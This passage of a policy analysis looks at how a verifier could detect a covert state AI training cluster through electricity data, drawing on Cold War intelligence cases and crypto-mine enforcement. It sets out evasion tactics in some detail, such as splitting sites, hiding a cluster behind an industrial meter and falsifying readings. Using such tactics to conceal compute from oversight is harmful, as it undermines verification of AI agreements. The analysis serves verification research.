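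A longer run is still less revealing than a larger load. Extra chips raise the ratio of load to noise by a factor of 1/e. Extra months raise it by at most 1/√e, and reach that maximum only if each month's error is independent of the others. At an efficiency e of 0.37, those factors are 2.7 and 1.6. If a state runs its cluster continuously, starting each run when the previous one ends, longer runs don't give the verifier even this advantage, and only reduce the number of models the state gets from the same electricity.

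There is a limit to how long a single run is worth continuing, because a later run with better methods or chips would overtake it. Rahman uses a formula from earlier work by Epoch AI:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At today's rates the limit is about four and a half months. A run that already takes four months at one site would then exceed it at any efficiency below about 0.9, so the state would have to settle for less computing per run. Under an agreement that slowed progress to 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, the limit would be 740 days. An agreement that holds back the whole field therefore also makes slow, inefficient training more worthwhile for a state that cheats.

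## What finer grid data and past searches for hidden loads show

In a large country, national and regional totals are too coarse to reveal a 300 MW cluster, whether or not the state splits it, so a verifier would need measurements from closer to the site. American intelligence had a similar problem in the 1950s, when it tried to use the electricity consumption of Soviet enrichment plants to estimate how much uranium they were enriching.

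### The power supply of the Urals

The first Soviet enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers and needs enormous amounts of electricity. A plant's output is proportional to the power it uses, so an analyst can estimate the output from the power.

*The Decryption of a Picture*, an article Lowenhaupt wrote for a secret CIA journal in 1967, describes two ways of estimating the power. CIA economists tried to estimate how much electricity the region generated and subtract its ordinary consumption. A verifier looking for a covert cluster would do much the same. Charles Reeves, an engineer who had controlled Boston's electricity supply, tried instead to reconstruct the network of lines and power stations around each suspected site. Managers doubted that either method would work, because Soviet censors removed anything useful from published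 articles about power in the Urals.

In August 1958 Reeves found a magazine photograph of the control room in Sverdlovsk, with a diagram of the regional grid on the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters. Reeves recognized one panel as a hydroelectric station near Perm because a trade journal had printed the layout of its lines. He then followed lines that the Soviet press had reported and identified other stations by counting their generators. He used more than 100 press articles, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, about 25 ground photographs and some balloon photographs. One book described a new line from a northern power station "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles long. Reeves measured that distance along the railway, and it ended at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of an enrichment plant.

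By April 1959 he had estimated that ten high-voltage lines supplied the plant with 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. Photographs taken by a U-2 spy plane that July showed that his estimate was only about 10% too high.

This is the best evidence that grid analysis can work against a secretive state, and Reeves used no Soviet statistics. But the CIA already knew where the plant was, and the plant used three times as much power as the reference cluster. Even so, his margin of error was 150 MW either way, half the cluster's load. For the plutonium complex at Kyshtym, he estimated 150 MW, plus or minus 30%. That 45 MW margin is larger than the load of a single site if the cluster is split into ten 30 MW sites, and clouds over Kyshtym prevented a check by U-2.

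Reeves also found up to 100 MW going to a closed area near Nizhnyaya Tura, but he couldn't tell from the power supply what the site was for. It turned out to make and store nuclear weapons. All three sites stood out on the diagram because they had large substations that no city needed. A 300 MW cluster would probably need a substation like that too, and satellites can now photograph the lines leading to it. A 30 MW site needs only the kind of connection a medium-sized factory has.

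### How centrifuges removed the signal

Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* reports that by 1965 American analysts knew fairly accurately how much power the Soviet diffusion plants received but were very unsure how efficiently they used it. Podvig's *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (2011) estimates that upgrades doubled the capacity of the diffusion plants at Verkh Neyvinsk between 1958 and 1962. An analyst who knew only the power supply couldn't have told how much of that increase came from better machines. A verifier who estimates a cluster's computing power from its electricity use has the same difficulty, because chips also differ in efficiency.

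The Soviet Union then switched to gas centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it and use far less electricity than diffusion. *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Bukharin, 2004) reports that by around 1990, when centrifuges had fully replaced diffusion, the electricity used for enrichment had fallen by a factor of ten, although capacity had doubled or tripled. Each unit of enrichment therefore needed 20 to 30 times less electricity.

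The first large centrifuge plant opened at Verkh Neyvinsk, in 1962–64 according to Bukharin and 1964–66 according to Podvig. Podvig estimates that it increased the site's capacity by 40%, adding 0.72 million separative work units a year (the standard measure of enrichment) to the existing 1.8 million. If the diffusion plants still drew about 900 MW, adding the same capacity by diffusion would have taken another 360 MW. Centrifuges as efficient as the later ones would have needed only 12 to 18 MW. The early models were probably less efficient, but the extra load was still almost certainly too small for Reeves's method to detect.

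American analysts missed the switch to centrifuges. In a 1964 intelligence estimate, they judged significant centrifuge production unlikely, partly because the diffusion plants were so large, although a pilot centrifuge plant had been running at the same site since 1957. The Soviet Union later installed many of its centrifuges inside the old diffusion halls, so analysts could learn little from the buildings either. It also did not object when Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the program, went home and patented the design, because that would have revealed its interest in the technology. Podvig calculates that centrifuges did about 70% of all Soviet enrichment up to 1988.

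AI chips are unlikely to improve that abruptly. At a rate of 1.34 times a year, a gain of 20 to 30 times takes 10 to 12 years. If training methods also cut the computing needed by a factor of three every year, the same gain takes a little over two years. Parties to an agreement that relied on power readings would often have to revise the conversion from megawatts to capability, which would sometimes require an inspector to look at the chips.

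As the load shrinks, searchers also have to get closer. Habib (2007) calculates in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* that the motors of 1,000 unshielded centrifuges emit radio waves detectable at 0.5 to 3 km. A circle with a radius of 3 km covers 28 square kilometers, so covering a country the size of Ireland would take about 2,500 such circles. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that sensors that pick up a data center's vibration, noise or radio emissions are useful for confirming a suspected site, especially underground, but not for searching a country.

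### The hunt for illegal cryptocurrency mines

Cryptocurrency mines resemble a covert AI cluster more closely than uranium plants do. They run specialized chips day and night, and several governments have tried to find illegal ones.

China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses the internet addresses of machines that join large mining pools to estimate where mining takes place. Its estimates show China's share of the world total falling to zero in July and August 2021, then returning to more than 20% in September. Machines supplying that share would have drawn very roughly 1,500 to 2,500 MW, at least five times the load of the reference cluster but only about 0.2% of Chinese demand. The Cambridge researchers thought that underground miners were relying on off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites. In December 2021, CNBC described an underground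 miner who had spread his machines over several sites so that none would stand out on the grid.

Chinese officials searched internet traffic as well as electricity records. In the autumn of 2021, regulators in Jiangsu province reported about 4,500 internet addresses involved in mining, with a combined demand of 260,000 kWh a day. That is an average of 11 MW, in a province where demand averages about 80,000 MW, so no provincial total could have revealed it. Miners have to contact mining pools, many of which have known addresses, but the sites of a covert cluster would need to contact only each other.

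National totals did help in Kazakhstan. Many miners moved there from China, and in 2021 the energy ministry reported that demand had risen by about 8% instead of the usual 1 or 2%. It estimated that unregistered mines used up to 1,200 MW, or 10.5 TWh a year, in a country that uses about 110 TWh. The reference cluster's load would have been a quarter of that size, and at a noise level of 1% a verifier would have had about a 65% chance of detecting it in a given year. The totals couldn't show where the mines were, so investigators had to find them one by one. By March 2022 they had shut down just over 100.

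Malaysian miners often bypass the meter and steal their electricity, which makes them hard to find in sales figures. The government says the national utility found 13,827 premises used for illegal mining between 2020 and August 2025, and lost about 4.6 billion ringgit (some $1.1 billion). If the stolen electricity was worth half a ringgit per kWh, the mines used about 9 TWh in total, an average of 180 MW. To find them, the utility has installed meters at local substations that show when more electricity enters a neighborhood than its customers pay for. The search took years even though the utility owned all the data and had a strong reason to look, and nobody knows how many mines it missed.

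Iran suspended all cryptocurrency mining for about four months in 2021 because of blackouts, and President Hassan Rouhani said that about 85% of it was unlicensed. The state power company has also offered rewards to people who report illegal machines. The company can read its own meters, so its use of informants suggests that electricity records alone weren't enough to find them. Some miners had hidden their machines behind the meters of factories and other customers with legitimate reasons to use power.

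Cryptocurrency mining is legal in the United States, so the task was only to count the mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an EIA list of 137 mining sites, some as large as 500 MW, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. At full power, they would use 90 TWh a year, as much as 34 reference clusters. EIA's regular sales statistics don't list mining separately. In early 2024 the agency tried to make miners report their electricity use, but it withdrew the survey after an industry group and a mining company sued. So the United States had no direct measure of how much electricity miners used, even though it is an open country with good statistics.

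All of these governments were looking for private miners. With a covert cluster, the government itself would be hiding the load, probably with the grid company's help.

### What hourly, substation and customer data add

Yearly totals add together millions of customers. Finer data separate them by time or by place, and separating them by place helps much more.

Hourly data help mainly because a training cluster keeps running when other demand is low. A region that uses 100 TWh a year has an average demand of about 11,400 MW, but on a mild spring night demand might fall to 7,500 MW. A 300 MW cluster is 2.6% of the average and 4% of the minimum. The larger share is useful, but it is far from enough to detect a cluster in a country the size of China.

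Readings taken every few seconds could also show sudden changes in demand. If ten sites in different regions train one model by ordinary data parallelism, a fault at one site makes the others wait, so demand may drop in all ten regions at almost the same moment. Few other loads so far apart would do this repeatedly. Nobody appears to have tested this as a way of finding clusters, and it would work less well with the decoupled version of DiLoCo, in which sites don't wait for each other.

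Using substation data reduces the noise directly, because each substation serves a limited area. The table compares the cluster's demand with national, regional and substation totals. The noise is assumed to be 1% for countries and regions, 3% for a large substation and 5% for a small one.

| What the verifier measures | Average demand (MW) | Noise (MW) | Ratio for one 300 MW site | Ratio for one of ten 30 MW sites |
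|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country the size of France | 51,500 | 515 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| A 100 TWh region | 11,400 | 114 | 2.6 | 0.26 |
| A large transmission substation | 500 | 15 | 20 | 2 |
| A substation serving one town | 40 | 2 | too large to connect | 15 |

Splitting a 300 MW load across ten sites no longer hides it if the verifier has data from town-level substations. Suppose a country has 10,000 of these substations and the verifier wants a 2.3% chance of a false alarm across all of them. The detection threshold then rises to 4.6 times the noise, which a 30 MW site still easily exceeds. Even if the state used sixty 5 MW sites, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one crossed the threshold.

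The main difficulty is that demand at a substation doesn't follow a bell curve, because factories open and close, and each one causes a jump as large as a hidden site would. If 1% of the 10,000 substations gained a large new customer in a year, the verifier would have to explain 100 innocent jumps. That number is manageable, but the verifier would need information about the customers.

Substation readings also make it much harder to leave a site out of the sales figures. Suppose 40 MW normally enters the town's network and customers pay for 38 MW, a 5% loss. If a hidden 30 MW site starts up and the utility doesn't report its sales, 70 MW enters and the apparent loss rises to 46%. In China's national figures, the whole 300 MW cluster would raise the loss rate by only 0.025 percentage points.

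Customer meters show each site's pattern of use, and utilities often read the meters of large customers every 15 or 30 minutes. A verifier could list every customer that uses more than, say, 5 MW and whose average demand is above 85% of its peak. That would exclude offices, but not factories, hospitals and declared data centers with loads as flat as an AI cluster's.

Meter data can also miss a cluster that shares a meter with a factory. A smelter that draws 500 MW could cut production to free 300 MW for a cluster behind the same meter, and the meter's readings would hardly change. The verifier would notice only by comparing the smelter's electricity use with its metal output.

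### What access an agreement would have to grant

Published hourly data are available only for large grid areas. Grid operators have finer readings from lines and large substations, and local utilities have them from small substations and customers' meters. In the United States, these records are spread across about 3,000 utilities. In China, two companies hold most of them, which would make the records easier to collect but also means the state has fewer companies to instruct if it wants to falsify them.

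For these data to be useful, an agreement would have to give the verifier at least:

- a register of every grid connection above a certain size, with its location, owner and stated purpose
- hourly readings from substations, delivered soon enough that officials have little time to alter them
- meter readings for large customers, or at least for those connected to a substation where demand has jumped
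- a right to ask what a large steady load is for, and to visit if the answer is unconvincing

A register with a 10 MW minimum would cover all ten of the 30 MW sites but none of the sixty 5 MW sites. The 1 MW minimum that Scher and Thiergart suggest would cover both groups, but the list would be far longer.

Officials could still falsify readings, but this is harder than falsifying yearly totals because the power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it, plus small losses. If officials lower one reading, it no longer agrees with the readings at the other ends of the lines. A state that controls every meter can adjust all the readings consistently, so the verifier would want its own sealed meters at some important points. It wouldn't need them everywhere, because officials would have to make the other readings agree with the ones they can't change.

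States would have good reasons to refuse to share detailed grid data. A detailed map of the grid shows an enemy which substations to bomb or hack, and customers' meter readings reveal how much factories produce. The Soviet Union treated the Urals grid as a military secret for the same reasons. As a compromise, a state could give the verifier load curves without names or exact locations, and disclose those details only for the few curves that look suspicious. This would protect most customers, but the verifier would need some assurance that the state hadn't left any curves out.

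Reeves's work shows that some grid analysis is possible without the utilities' cooperation, but it took him eight months to estimate the load of one large plant that the CIA already knew about.

### More sites, more chances of discovery

Splitting a cluster lowers the load at each site but gives the verifier more sites to find. If each of n sites has a chance p of discovery in a given period, and the discoveries are independent, the chance that the verifier finds at least one is

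1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Number of sites | p = 2% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 33% | 64% | 88% |

If each of twenty sites has an independent 5% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one is 64%. If the 5% is a yearly chance, this rises to 87% over two years.

The table holds p constant down each column, but a smaller site is usually harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it employs fewer people and leaves fewer records. Splitting a cluster reduces the state's risk only if p falls enough to offset the larger number of sites. If an undivided 300 MW site has a 50% chance of discovery, each of ten 30 MW sites must have a chance below 6.7%, less than a seventh of the original, for the overall risk to fall.

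As sites shrink from 300 to 30 MW, the chance of detecting each one, p, seems unlikely to fall faster than the number of sites grows. A 30 MW site still has distinctive cooling equipment and is well above the size at which satellite detection starts to fail. Below 10 MW, p may fall that fast. Splitting a cluster into ten regional sites could therefore hide the load from regional statistics but increase the total risk of discovery. Splitting it into very small sites could reduce both the risk of discovery and the risk of the load showing up in regional statistics, but training would be much less efficient.

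The Soviet case fits this pattern. Bukharin finds that by 1965 American intelligence had identified every Soviet site that produced plutonium or enriched uranium. It may not have known about several institutes and factories that designed or made the non-nuclear parts of warheads. These were in ordinary cities and had no distinctive signature.

Discoveries aren't independent, either. All the sites might rely on one security service, which could be good or bad at its job. If p is the same at every site and equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is still 5%, but the chance of finding at least one of twenty sites falls from 64% to 52%. On the other hand, one discovery may lead to the rest. The sites probably share suppliers, staff and communication lines, and Rahman thinks inspecting even one node could expose the whole operation. He also warns that a regulator who finds a node may be unable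 to prove that it belongs to a larger training run.

### Registries, whistleblowers and inspections

Most ways of finding the extra sites don't depend on electricity data. Rahman rates six countermeasures against distributed training, separately for private developers and for states. The ratings are his own judgments rather than measurements.

| Countermeasure | Against private developers | Against a state | Burden on others |
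|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme |
| Internet traffic monitoring | Very low | Very low | Medium |

He recommends the first four. No measure gets a "high" rating against a state, which is the case that matters for a covert cluster.

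A chip registry is especially useful against distributed training because a split cluster needs more chips for the same output. Rahman would combine it with chips whose location can be verified. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 km away. If many chips stopped replying, that would also be a warning. But most existing chips lack this feature and it is hard to add, so a state could still use older chips it set aside before the agreement.

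Rahman rates traffic monitoring low because each of his nodes needs under 40 Mbps, less than an ordinary American household connection provides, and encryption hides what they send. The rating may be too low for large regional sites that synchronize at every step, because a verifier might notice the dedicated fiber they need. If those sites used DiLoCo over slower links, his rating would probably hold.

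His memory limit would require registration of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, even if its computing power is below the threshold. This closes a loophole for small nodes but makes no difference to a 30 MW site, which is already far above the threshold. Financial investigations, which he also discusses, should be more useful. At his prices, 230,000 H100s with servers and networking would cost about $11.6 billion. He thinks such spending is easy to detect when private companies do it in a market economy. A state, however, can hide it in a military budget.

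Whistleblowers become more likely as the number of sites grows, since each site needs people to build and run it. Rahman takes as his model the US securities regulator's whistleblower program, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. He rates such programs low against states because they can't easily reach or protect people abroad. The Soviet Union kept its nuclear workers in closed cities, censored their letters, and sent prisoners who had built the sites to remote camps afterward. But it had to let the program's German scientists go home, and Bukharin reports that they gave the West much of its early information about the program. A state that builds its cluster with foreign engineers or equipment would run a similar risk.

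An inspection can establish what a site is for, but a verifier can carry out only a few. Rahman cites as a precedent the nuclear arms treaty that allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each per year. At that rate, visiting the 100 substations with unexplained jumps in the earlier example would take more than five years, so the verifier would first have to rule out most of them using customer records, satellite images or informants. Rahman also recommends coordinating inspections of suspected sites instead of visiting them one at a time, because decoupled training continues when one site drops out.
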